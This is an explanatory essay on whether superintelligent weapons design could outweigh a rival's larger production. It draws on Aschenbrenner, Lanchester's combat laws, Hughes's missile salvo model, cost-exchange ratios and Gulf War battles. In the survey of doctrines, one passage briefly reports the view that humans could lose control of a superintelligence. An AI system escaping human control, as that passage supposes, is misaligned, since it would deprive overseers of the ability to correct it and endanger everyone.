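# Whether superhuman weapons design could yield advantages no amount of production offsets

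## What would it mean for a weapon to make a rival's production irrelevant?

A government can buy a few excellent aircraft or many ordinary ones, and planners mostly assume that enough ordinary ones will wear the excellent ones down. Some writers on artificial intelligence doubt that this will stay true. They expect AI systems to become far better than people at research and engineering, and to design weapons, sensors and defences so good that a rival's larger output of ships, missiles and drones would no longer matter. Other writers, several of them scholars of war, expect real gains, but not large enough to make production irrelevant.

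Suppose one state has better AI, while its rival has larger factories and can therefore field more missiles and drones each year and replace more of what it loses. The dispute is over which advantage would win a war between them. The United States and China resemble this pair. In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays on the race to build advanced AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) placed the leading laboratories in the United States and Britain, and noted that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States possesses.

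A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual task, including research and engineering. Mass is the number of weapons, munitions and people that a side can field and replace. It includes replacement because factories matter more in a long war than the stock a side starts with. Better AI might bring a design lead, which is how far one side's best weapon designs are ahead of its rival's, measured in years of ordinary progress. Measuring in years is useful because a short lead in AI might produce a long lead in design. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much as the 20 to 30 years of technology that he estimates separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

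Much of this literature uses a broader term, decisive strategic advantage, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom meant a level of technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Readers disagreed about whether anyone had ever had such an advantage. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one participant proposed the American atomic monopoly of 1945, arguing that the United States might have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities and kept building bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a huge part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. He thought losing a few more cities would only have pushed Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. The dispute can't be settled, because that war never happened, but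 it bears directly on whether a small number of revolutionary weapons could overcome an enormous army.

Some later definitions require less than Bostrom's, and others more. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a position of unrivalled dominance in which one side's forces greatly outmatch its competitors'. This resembles Bostrom's definition but requires much less, since a state can greatly outmatch its enemies and still be unable to rule them. The blogger Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, sets a stricter test of capability. The holder must be able to stop every other actor from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. Pimpale also requires plausible political will, so a weapon that its owner would never fire confers no decisive advantage. In the early Cold War, some American officers wanted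 to strike before the Soviet Union had a usable arsenal, but President Eisenhower balked at the death toll.

Having a decisive strategic advantage is different from making a rival's production irrelevant, though the two are easily confused. A state could achieve world domination by outproducing everyone, in which case production would have been decisive. A new weapon could also make a rival's fleet useless in one stretch of ocean without changing the world order.

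### Three claims of different strength

People who say that superhuman weapons design would beat superior numbers may be making any of three claims, and they tend to use evidence for the weakest to support the strongest.

The mildest claim is that the AI-designed weapon achieves the same effect for less money. If AI cuts the cost of a missile by two thirds, the leading state gets three for the price of one, but a rival with three times the budget can still match it. The leader has become better at production, which matters as much as it did before.

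A much stronger claim is that the new weapon destroys many of the rival's weapons for each one lost. Suppose the rival loses fifty drones for each one it destroys. On the simplest arithmetic, it needs fifty times as many to break even, or 500,000 against the leader's 10,000. Its economy may not be able to support that many, and during a war the difference between "unaffordable" and "impossible" may not matter much. But a finite number of drones would still offset the advantage, and the rival may become able to build that many as its economy grows. Aschenbrenner thinks that automated economies might grow by tens of percent a year, and at 30 percent a year output rises tenfold in about nine years. A rival that automated its own factories could then afford a loss ratio that would have bankrupted it a decade earlier.

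A weapon would make a rival's production irrelevant if no increase in output, even a thousandfold one, would improve the rival's chance of achieving its aim in the war. Write *N* for the rival's output and *P(N)* for that chance. If production is irrelevant, *P* stays the same as *N* rises. If the new weapon is only cheaper, or only destroys many of the rival's weapons for each one lost, *P* still rises with *N*, and the question is how steeply. A weapon could keep *P* flat only by keeping the rival's forces out of the fight altogether. It might destroy them before they move, cut them off from anyone who could give them orders, or present them with something their munitions cannot find, reach or damage. Killing them very efficiently would not be enough, because the rival could, in principle, produce enough to make up for its losses.

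Each of these claims needs different evidence. Prices and test-range results can show that a weapon is cheaper for the same effect. Showing a ruinous ratio takes results sustained over months against an opponent who is adapting, and some estimate of how much that opponent can lose and still keep fighting. One lopsided battle is weak evidence, since the loser may only have been surprised or badly led. To show that production is irrelevant, one would want trials in which a hundredfold increase in the attacker's numbers does not make it more successful, or a physical reason why numbers cannot help. One would also need grounds for thinking that the rival has no way around the weapon.

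Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with some 300 missiles, "99%" of which Israel and its allies intercepted, as a sign of what superior technology can do. If that figure is right, about three missiles got through. At the same rate, 300 out of 30,000 would get through, and the actual number would probably be higher, because an attacker can try to send more weapons at once than the defence can engage. The attack may be evidence of a very favourable exchange ratio, though whether that ratio is ruinous depends on what the interceptors cost, but it is not evidence that numbers had stopped mattering.

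### Who expects what

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published opinion into three camps. Proponents of the dominance doctrine expect the first state or company with superintelligence to be able to neutralise its opponents using few resources, because AI that improves AI would make a small lead insurmountable and the same systems would then do the military research. Proponents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. Proponents of the extinction doctrine largely share the first camp's forecast of AI progress but think that people will lose control of the superintelligence. If they are right, it hardly matters whose factories are larger, since the dispute over weapons and production assumes that some government stays in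 control of the superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest case for dominance. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the smartest human, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to going from horses and trenches to tank armies in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and intercontinental missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth and precision weapons. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or everything that could slow progress, but he still thinks the advantage would be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents.

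However, his argument relies heavily on quantity. He expects robot factories to produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones, with thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. A state that won this way would have won by outproducing its rival. This may be a good argument for a decisive strategic advantage, but it gives almost no support to the idea that design alone could make a rival's production irrelevant. His examples of that are superhuman hacking, which he thinks might shut down a less advanced military, and a few openly speculative items, such as deactivating every nuclear weapon from a distance.

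AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang distinguish two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" is superiority in every kind of conflict short of nuclear war, with the rival's nuclear deterrent still intact. A "strategic monopoly" goes further. As Amadori and colleagues quote them, a state that achieved one through AI could reshape world affairs on its own terms, and sole possession of superintelligence might make a nation as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The distinction matters because a weapon could plausibly deliver subnuclear dominance without coming near a strategic monopoly. Pimpale reports their conclusion that if other states believe such an advantage is coming, they have a strong incentive to attack the leader's AI projects before it arrives.

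Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND treat such a weapon as a contingency and do not estimate its likelihood. Their subject is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) listed as the first problem the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon" that would by itself give its owner a decisive edge. His example is a cyberattack that disables the victim's ability to retaliate in kind. Such an attack would by itself leave the victim's missiles and shipyards intact. Mitre lists the balance of "precision versus mass" under a different problem, a slower systemic shift, in which he thinks adopting a technology well matters more than having it first. He recommends searching for potential pathways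 to a wonder weapon and having plans ready in case China finds one.

A middle view is that AI matters mainly because it makes known but unaffordable systems affordable. Pimpale argues that early superintelligence will reach known technologies before unknown ones because they are easier, so its first dangerous products would be things that engineers would have built within 20 to 50 years anyway. A state with a workable route to domination would also have reason to take it at once, since a competitor might catch up while it waited for something more exotic. Pimpale's later post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* applies this argument to missile defence. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit, and Pimpale thinks that AI-driven savings could make thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 space-based ones affordable.

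AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* gives illustrative prices for the same idea. If one more missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses the spending race. If the leading state automates most of its design, systems integration and production labour while its enemy's costs stay the same, the race could reverse. On those figures, the defender's costs would have to fall more than tenfold, which is a very large reduction but not an absurd one if labour really makes up most of the cost. This is an extreme form of the price claim, in which the cost ratio becomes ruinous for the enemy. It still doesn't make the enemy's production irrelevant, because the leading state has to build and launch 100,000 interceptors, and the enemy can respond by building more missiles.

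The sceptics are mostly political scientists. James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, objects to assuming any capability that the laws of physics allow, because this yields infinitely many dire threats and no way to plan against them. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. For instance, a brilliant idea for a drone swarm does not supply the factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions needed to turn it into a working force. He suspects that the state that gains the most militarily from AGI may be the one that uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient, in which case production would matter more than it does now.

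Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the military gains from advanced AI would be real but are easy to overstate. He argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose to opponents who avoid being predictable, and that they would soon find counters to whatever gave it an edge. He also argues that firepower between advanced armies is now so intense that no system survives long on the battlefield, so even the army with the better AI would need constant replacements and be limited by its rate of resupply. He expects advanced AI to widen the gap between armies that use it and weak armies that do not, but to bring smaller gains against an advanced military.

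So production matters in both Aschenbrenner's account of robot factories and Fearon's account of an efficient defence industry, though the two are at opposite ends of the debate. Few people argue that a weapon could make a rival's production completely irrelevant, and those who come close rely on cyberattack or on technologies that nobody has yet described. Believing that such a weapon is possible can do harm even if the belief is false. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage, poses serious national security risks for the United States.

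### The nuclear test

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state gets it by spreading its weapons among submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried silos, so that no enemy can be confident of destroying them all. The state needs only a handful of surviving warheads to destroy a handful of cities, and it can do this without first defeating the attacker's army. To escape this threat, an enemy must either carry out a disarming first strike, which aims to destroy the state's nuclear forces before it can use them, or stop whatever the state launches in reply.

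Nuclear weapons also supply the one clear case in which relative output has already stopped mattering, and the weaker side benefits. As Fearon points out, North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States, 2 percent of China's and a minuscule economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, and more tanks and soldiers, but these don't make it any more able to invade and depose the Kim regime. North Korea only had to produce enough for a believable threat. Before 1945, a state that size would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another.

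Nuclear-armed rivals are the hardest test for any AI-designed weapon. A lopsided ratio of losses may be enough to defeat a conventional army, but an attacker that destroys 99 of a rival's 100 nuclear warheads may still lose a city. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that to turn a technological edge into a decisive strategic advantage, a state would have to overcome the most potent deterrent its rivals could build, including whatever they add once they see the danger. According to Pimpale, that deterrent would fail only if the victim's leaders could not or would not order retaliation, the weapons did not survive to carry it out, or the retaliation did too little harm to the attacker to matter.

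Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and mass-produced interceptors could together make a rival's production irrelevant. Fearon thinks no state could be confident of success in an operation with thousands of steps and no rehearsal. Weisiger thinks no rational government would attempt one while nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find.

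## How much better must a weapon be to cancel a rival's numbers?

To break even, a side outnumbered three to one needs weapons three times as good in some kinds of fighting and nine times as good in others. In missile combat, the result can depend on whether the attacker fires slightly more missiles than the defender can stop. Analysts have worked on the problem since at least 1902, when J. V. Chase, a US Navy lieutenant, derived equations for war games at the Naval War College. The Navy kept his paper confidential until 1972, so the equations are named after Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who derived them independently during the First World War.

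### Lanchester's two laws

Imagine a battle in which every unit can see and fire at the enemy, and a gunner who destroys one target moves straight on to the next. Let *G* be the number of units left to the technically better side (green), and *R* the number left to its larger rival (red). Each green unit destroys *g* red units per hour, and each red unit destroys *r* green ones:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -gG, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = -rR$$

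MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, finds the winner without working out how long the battle takes. Dividing one equation by the other removes the time and leaves *rR dR = gG dG*. Integrating both sides gives

$$rR^2 - gG^2 = \text{constant}$$

This quantity never changes sign, so the side that starts with the larger term wins a fight to the finish. A force's strength is therefore the effectiveness of its units times the *square* of their number, which is why people call this the square law. Numbers count twice because a larger force has more guns firing and gives the enemy more targets to destroy. A side outnumbered *n* to 1 needs weapons *n*² times as effective to draw.

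Suppose 1,000 green units meet 3,000 red ones. Squaring the numbers gives 1 million against 9 million, so green's weapons must be nine times as effective as red's for a draw, in which both sides fight to the last unit. If they are sixteen times as effective, green starts with a strength of 16 million against 9 million and wins with 7 million left. Dividing that by 16 and taking the square root gives about 660 green survivors.

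The linear law applies when neither side can aim, and each fires into an area where it knows the enemy to be. A random shot is more likely to hit something if the area holds more targets, so each side's losses depend on both numbers:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -gRG, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = -rRG$$

The same division now shows that *rR − gG* stays constant. Strength is proportional to numbers, so a side outnumbered *n* to 1 needs weapons only *n* times as effective to draw. Green's 1,000 units draw if their weapons are three times as effective, and about 810 of them survive if their weapons are sixteen times as effective. Lanchester thought that ancient hand-to-hand fighting also followed this law.

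Good tactics can make the square law behave like the linear one. MacKay shows that if green can split red into *n* equal parts and fight them one after another, red's strength falls *n*-fold. Fighting three successive battles against 1,000 units each requires a threefold edge, instead of the ninefold edge needed against all 3,000 at once. He also argues that a small, vastly superior force surrounded by targets may at first fight under something like the linear law, because its opponents cannot use their full numbers, though it may still lose the later stages.

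Tripling both a ship's firepower and its staying power (the number of hits it can take and still fight) gives it a ninefold edge, because Chase's equations multiply the two. No single quality has to improve ninefold, so the square law is easier to overcome at odds of three to one than it looks. At a hundred to one, though, the product has to reach 10,000.

Effectiveness differs from the exchange ratio, which is one side's losses divided by the other's in the same fighting. In the drawn battle, red loses 3,000 units and green 1,000, an exchange ratio of three, although green's weapons are nine times as effective. Under the square law, the exchange ratio worsens for green as red's numbers grow. If green destroys fifty drones for each one it loses when the sides are equal in number, it will destroy only five for each loss when red has ten times as many. A loss ratio recorded against a small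 enemy force is therefore a poor guide to what would happen against a large one.

### Missiles and thresholds

Gunfire wears a force down gradually, and nobody can shoot down the shells. Missiles arrive in a burst, the defender can intercept some of them, and one or two hits may put a ship out of action. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, published a model of this kind of fighting, which he had set out at greater length in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992). The losses from one salvo are

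$$\text{ships lost} = \frac{\text{accurate missiles arriving} - \text{missiles intercepted}}{\text{hits needed per ship}}$$

with a floor of zero, since a defence that can stop more missiles than arrive does not bring ships back to life. "Lost" here means out of action for the rest of the battle. Sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance, by Hughes's estimate.

A fleet of ten ships, each able to stop 16 missiles and each disabled by two hits, can intercept 160 missiles without loss. An attacker who goes from 50 missiles to 160 therefore more than triples its salvo but still does no damage. Another 20 missiles would get through and decide the battle by disabling all ten ships. If 200 missiles arrived, 40 would get through, which is twice the number needed to disable the fleet and probably enough to sink it.

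This is the clearest formal case in which extra numbers are useless up to a point and then decisive. The rival's chance of success, *P(N)*, stays near zero as output grows, then rises sharply past a threshold. If an attacker doubles its numbers in a test and still fails, that does not show that numbers have stopped mattering, because the threshold may lie just beyond the largest salvo tested.

The threshold of 160 also depends on the ships being able to protect one another. If each ship can stop only the missiles aimed at itself, an attacker can fire 18 at each of the eight ships and disable them all with 144. Hughes says more generally that spreading fire evenly may waste an entire strike, while concentrating it at least destroys the targeted ships.

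In Hughes's model, a fleet with half as many ships as its enemy can match it if each ship has twice the striking, defensive and staying power of an enemy ship. He found that the number of ships was a fleet's most consistently valuable attribute, while the value of any other depended on the case. Aristomenis Lalis, a student at the Naval Postgraduate School, tabulated results for many combinations and found no general pattern. Hughes attributes this to ships carrying far more firepower than they can absorb. When each side can destroy the other in one blow, small differences in warning or timing can reverse the result.

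He illustrates this with the carrier battles of 1942, in which finding the enemy first was worth more than an extra carrier. One carrier's aircraft could put about one enemy carrier out of action. Suppose three carriers face two. If the three strike first, they disable both opponents and lose nothing. If the two strike first, they leave only one opposing carrier, which can no longer win. If both sides strike at once, the larger fleet wins but loses two of its three ships. In a continuous gun battle, it would have lost the equivalent of about three quarters of one ship.

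A design lead in sensors might therefore offset numbers even if the missiles were ordinary. Hughes goes further, arguing that a warship is unassailable if it outranges its enemies, can reliably detect and target every one of them as it approaches, and never has to come closer for its mission. But the ship needs a missile for each attacker, so enough attackers can overwhelm it, as they can any other defence. If it carries 100 missiles, it cannot stop 150 enemies.

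### When a rival can buy its way past

Whether the attacker can afford to exceed the threshold depends on the cost-exchange ratio, *c*, which is the cost of stopping one more attacking weapon divided by the cost of building and sending that weapon. A defender who spends *D* can stop everything an attacker sends for *D/c*, so the attacker saturates the defence by spending more than that.

At a ratio of 2, the attacker needs to spend only half as much as the defender, while at one tenth it has to spend ten times as much. If the rival can spend *m* times as much as the leading state on this contest, the leading state stays ahead only while the ratio *c* is below 1/*m*. AI Frontiers' illustrative prices for missiles and interceptors give a ratio of 10. Against a rival with three times its budget, the defender would have to cut that ratio to below one third, a thirtyfold improvement.

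Estimating *c* from the price of a single interceptor can make it look too low. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, the interceptor cost of stopping one doubles, and radars and launchers add to it. The attacker also chooses where to strike, so a defender who has five bases to protect and can't move interceptors between them in time must buy the same capacity five times, which raises a ratio of one tenth to one half.

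A weapon that is cheap to fire can still be expensive to add capacity to. A laser might cost almost nothing to fire, but if it needs five seconds per missile, it can stop only twelve in a minute. To stop a thirteenth in that minute, the defender has to buy another laser. The ratio should use the cost of that second laser, spread over the missiles it can stop.

A rival that falls short of the threshold gets nothing for its money, whereas in ordinary attrition every extra tank does some damage. The rival therefore has a strong reason either to build far more missiles than it needs or to stop building that kind and look for another way to attack.

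### How well the models fit real battles

The square law's best-known success is Iwo Jima, where American forces fought the Japanese garrison in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) recounts how J. H. Engel matched the law to daily American troop figures in 1954. A reanalysis in 2022 gave it an R² of 0.994, meaning that it accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the data. But on the same battle the linear law scored 0.903 and the logarithmic law scored 0.941. The logarithmic law implausibly assumes that a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. Since even that law fits well, a high R² on Iwo Jima is weak evidence about which law is true.

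The theory fits larger land battles much less well. The main test cases are Kursk, the German–Soviet tank battle of 1943, and the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, because historians have daily records for both sides. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews the earlier results. Counting only troops actually in combat at Kursk, Lucas and Dinges got an R² of 0.622 for the linear law, 0.535 for the logarithmic law and 0.289 for the square law. When they divided the battle into four phases, such as German attacks on prepared defences and the German withdrawal, the R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. A formula that ignored troop numbers and used only the average losses in each phase also reached about 0.8, so knowing who was attacking what was apparently as useful as knowing how many soldiers there were.

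Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tried a wide range of coefficients and concluded that no Lanchester law fitted well, so it hardly mattered which one was used. An early analysis of ten days of the Ardennes campaign favoured the linear law, but *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), which covered the whole campaign and added air sorties, found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) also concludes that the Lanchester tests failed for both Kursk and the Ardennes.

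In their own test on Kursk, Pincombe and colleagues found the opposite of what the square law predicts. The Soviets should have lost fewer men for each German lost on days when they outnumbered the Germans by more, but they lost more, with a correlation of 0.70. One suggested explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this could produce the whole pattern. Headcount may also be a bad measure of how much fire an army produces. They found that, for most of the battle, the tonnage of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired had no relation to the number of German soldiers fighting. Soviet losses did follow German ammunition use multiplied by Soviet numbers, with a correlation of 0.89.

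If the square law overstates the value of numbers, a smaller side needs a smaller advantage in quality than the law implies. MacKay describes a general formula in which strength is proportional to numbers raised to some power, 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. The best-fitting power varies so much between battles that he considers the formula of little use for predicting any particular one. Dean Hartley's analysis of many battles implies a power of about 0.7. The table shows how much more effective a smaller force would need to be for a draw.

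| Rival's numerical advantage | Square law | Linear law | Hartley's power of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 9 times | 3 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 to 1 | 100 times | 10 times | 5 times |
| 100 to 1 | 10,000 times | 100 times | 25 times |

The right-hand column probably overstates the value of quality. Attackers often gather large numbers because the defender has good positions, so a statistical fit that leaves out the positions will make the numbers look less useful than they were. Even so, the best land data contradict the square law, so it does not prove that a small, advanced force must lose to a large one.

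Hughes gives two reasons why the square law does badly on land. Defenders protect themselves with terrain and fortifications, and armies often win by pinning the enemy down or taking ground without killing many people. He thinks the equations suit naval combat better. His student Thomas Beall tested simple models on 14 naval battles from the two world wars and judged them "a fair representation of reality". But Beall had to supply the hit rates, when ships opened fire, and which targets each ship shot at. An analyst planning a future war knows none of these, and Hughes thinks the models have no power to predict a battle in advance.

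There is less data on missile combat. *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994) covers attacks from 1967 onwards. Missiles hit 91 percent of the time against ships with no defences, 68 percent against ships that could have defended themselves but did not, and 26 percent against ships that did. An average of 1.2 hits put a ship out of action. Hughes assumed that a defence stops every missile until it reaches capacity, but these defences let some through, often when only a few were fired at once. If a defence lets through a fixed share of missiles, each additional missile adds to the expected damage. Real defences probably do some of both, which would replace the sharp threshold in the formula with a steep but gradual change.

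Interception also had almost no combat record until recently. Schulte could confirm only one case in which a ship shot down an incoming missile. *A Flotilla to Support a Strategy of Offshore Control* (2012), which covers more than 200 missiles fired at sea, reports that the ships that defended themselves successfully used means other than surface-to-air missiles. Steven Wills of the Center for Maritime Strategy counts no hits on defended warships during the Red Sea fighting from late 2023 to spring 2024, when American and allied ships were shooting down missiles and drones fired from Yemen. However, the attackers never fired a large salvo, and nobody had by then fired one at any naval force, so the threshold at the centre of Hughes's model had still not been properly tested in war.

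Computer simulations give the salvo model more support, but they are weaker evidence. Armstrong, an operations researcher, compared a probabilistic version of the model with simulations of 486 scenarios. It matched them well except when the missiles' results were correlated, so that if one hit, others were likely to hit too. An untested weapon's results could easily be correlated, since one hidden flaw might make every copy fail together.

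### What the equations leave out

Terrain is only one of the things Lanchester's equations leave out. Armies under heavy fire spread out and hide, and under the linear law a force that spreads over four times the area suffers a quarter of the losses from the same unaimed fire. A weaker side can therefore make a better weapon less effective without building anything. Concealment matters at sea too. Nyland (1979), in *Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, calculated that confusion over which ship was which limited an attacker more than the ships' ability to ward off sea-skimming missiles. The equations also omit luck, and *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes much of their mismatch with recorded battles to that omission.

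The basic equations also assume that every unit has enough fuel and ammunition and fights until it is destroyed. Real armies run short, retreat and surrender, which could help either side. A small force may use up its best munitions while most of the enemy is still alive, or a new weapon may frighten the enemy into surrendering while its factories are still running. No attrition formula can predict when a weapon will overcome greater numbers in this second way.

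For a dispute about production, the most serious omission is replacement. MacKay notes that one can add reinforcements to Lanchester's equations without much difficulty. If the rival's factories deliver *p* new units a day, its numbers change by

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = p - gG$$

If 1,000 superior machines each destroy one drone every ten days, they destroy 100 a day in total, and a rival that builds 120 a day still gains 20. To offset that production, the superior side must destroy weapons at least as fast as the rival can make them, and keep doing so after its own losses.

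### What "no amount of production" would require

Under Lanchester's laws, enough extra units can offset any finite advantage in weapon quality. If one side's weapons are a million times as effective, its rival wins a square-law battle with slightly more than 1,000 times as many units, and a linear-law battle with slightly more than a million times as many.

In practice, a weapon can cancel a rival's numbers if overwhelming it would take more than the rival can build with its money, materials, energy and time. A defence that can stop 100,000 missiles makes the rival's missile production irrelevant if the rival could never launch more than 20,000 at once. This advantage depends on the rival's economy as well as the weapon, so it can disappear as that economy grows. If the rival's capacity grows 30 percent a year, it will close even a tenfold gap in about nine years unless the defender keeps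 adding capacity too.

Decoys could in principle remove the threshold. In the fuller version of his model, Hughes subtracts interceptions from the salvo, then multiplies what remains by the share of missiles that decoys fail to fool. If that share is zero, a salvo of any size does no damage. Something close to this happened in October 1973. Schulte records that Syrian boats fired eight Soviet-made Styx missiles at Israeli boats off Latakia, and decoys deceived all eight. Two days later Egyptian boats fired sixteen off Baltim, and again none hit. In Schulte's whole record, alert ships that used such measures defeated every salvo. More missiles with the same weakness would not have helped, but missiles with a different guidance system might have.

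Alternatively, a weapon could reduce *p* directly by wrecking factories, power stations or launchers. If *p* falls to zero and stays there, the leading state has to defeat only what the rival has already built. The attacker must get through whatever protects the factories, so the salvo arithmetic applies again with the roles reversed, and it must attack again whenever the rival rebuilds. Such a weapon would help most in a long conventional war and least against a nuclear arsenal that the rival has already built.

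## What have large leads in weapons technology achieved in past wars?

In early 1991, an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and lost far fewer people than almost anyone had predicted. The war is Aschenbrenner's main example of what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He also says the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in troops, tanks and artillery, although an army attacking entrenched defenders normally wants three to five times their manpower.

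### The Gulf War

The casualty figures for the 1991 Gulf War are fairly well supported. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) gives 240 dead out of 795,000 coalition troops. Totals near 290 usually include fatal accidents, which probably explains the difference. Biddle's figures also imply that Iraq had about 3,850 tanks in the area when the war began, so it could have lost 3,000. But aircraft had destroyed nearly half of them before the ground attack started. The American VII Corps, which did the heaviest ground fighting, destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and lost at most 36 armoured vehicles of all kinds to enemy fire.

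Aschenbrenner's claim about numbers is wrong for the Gulf War as a whole, since Biddle finds that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre. Iraq had also bought its best tanks abroad and was under a United Nations embargo, so it could not replace its losses, and the fighting was over in about six weeks. Because a larger, richer and better-armed side beat a smaller one with almost no production, the war provides little evidence about whether quality can defeat a rival with bigger factories.

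Some of the battles are better evidence because the Iraqis were not outnumbered in them. On 26 February, three American cavalry troops came out of a sandstorm into a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles in the whole battle, and Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of about the same size head-on and wiped out its armour without losing a soldier.

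Even the best published forecast before the 1991 Gulf War overestimated coalition casualties threefold, and most were more than ten times too high. The coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which was itself a rout. Experts in 1990 doubted that new weapons could produce such lopsided results, which is a reason to be cautious about similar doubts today.

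Biddle argues that none of the usual explanations is enough to account for the loss rate. Air power doesn't fully explain it, because at least 600 Iraqi tanks survived and fought back, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Better tanks don't fully explain it either, because the US Marines attacked in tanks of a 1960s design and lost fewer of them than the Army lost of its modern M1A1s. Poor Iraqi soldiering is not enough by itself, since earlier armies had beaten comparably bad opponents and suffered at least ten times the losses.

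He argues that the new technology was devastating because the Iraqis made mistakes it could exploit. Western crews dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil they dig out. The Republican Guard piled loose sand around its vehicles, which revealed the vehicles' positions to the Americans and did not stop tank rounds. The Guard's forward observers failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their tanks, so many ran to air raid shelters when the shooting began.

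Biddle tested this with a computer reconstruction of 73 Easting, which the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had built from minute-by-minute records of the battle. Users could refight the battle after changing the equipment or correcting a mistake. The table shows how many of the roughly 68 American vehicles were lost in each version. Thermal sights detect heat, so they let a gunner see through darkness and blowing sand.

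| Change from the real battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis properly dug in | 5 |
| Iraqis warned of the attack | about 2 |
| Iraqis properly dug in and warned | almost 50 |
| Americans without thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans without thermal sights, Iraqis warned | 39 |
| Americans without thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| American units strung out as they arrived | more than 25 |

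When the simulated Iraqis corrected both mistakes, their own losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. The Americans, with the same tanks, sights and aircraft as before, went from destroying 43 vehicles for each one they lost to losing more than three for every two they destroyed. A thermal sight can't detect a tank that is below ground level. If the tank stays there until its own crew can see a target, the fighting starts at short range, where the better sight hardly helps.

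Correcting only one of the mistakes barely helped the Iraqis. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons increase a skilled army's advantage over an unskilled one, but make much less difference in a war between two skilled armies.

### Biddle's critics

The political scientist Daryl Press thinks that either the technology or the difference in skill alone would have been enough for a rout. His evidence for skill is the battle of Burqan, where Marines without the latest equipment repelled an Iraqi attack and lost nobody. His evidence for technology is Wadi al-Batin, where he says Iraqi guns could not penetrate the M1's armour even at very close range.

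Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replies to Press that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which has always led to fewer losses than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored four to eleven hits in total, knocking out four M1s by hitting the thinner armour on the sides or rear. This is a good answer because it shows that the M1 was not invulnerable, even to poor gunners. Biddle also objects that Press explains why the coalition won easily, when the puzzle is why it had only a tenth of the losses of earlier easy victories.

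Two other critics, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, argue that Biddle's case rests almost entirely on a simulation of one short battle. They instead credit the coalition's better knowledge of where both sides' forces were. Biddle points out that the simulation fills eight of his article's forty pages, and that he tested the role of air power against the Air Force's survey of the war. A third critic, Thomas Keaney, gives most of the credit to air power.

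The simulation is still the only source for the figure of almost 50 losses, and it has limits. A competent American commander who found the enemy alert and well dug in might have waited for artillery instead of driving straight at them. The program also gives troops American levels of skill in everything except the errors that the analysts put in. The "corrected" Iraqis were therefore far better than any real Iraqi unit, and better digging and a working radio would not have been enough to save the Republican Guard.

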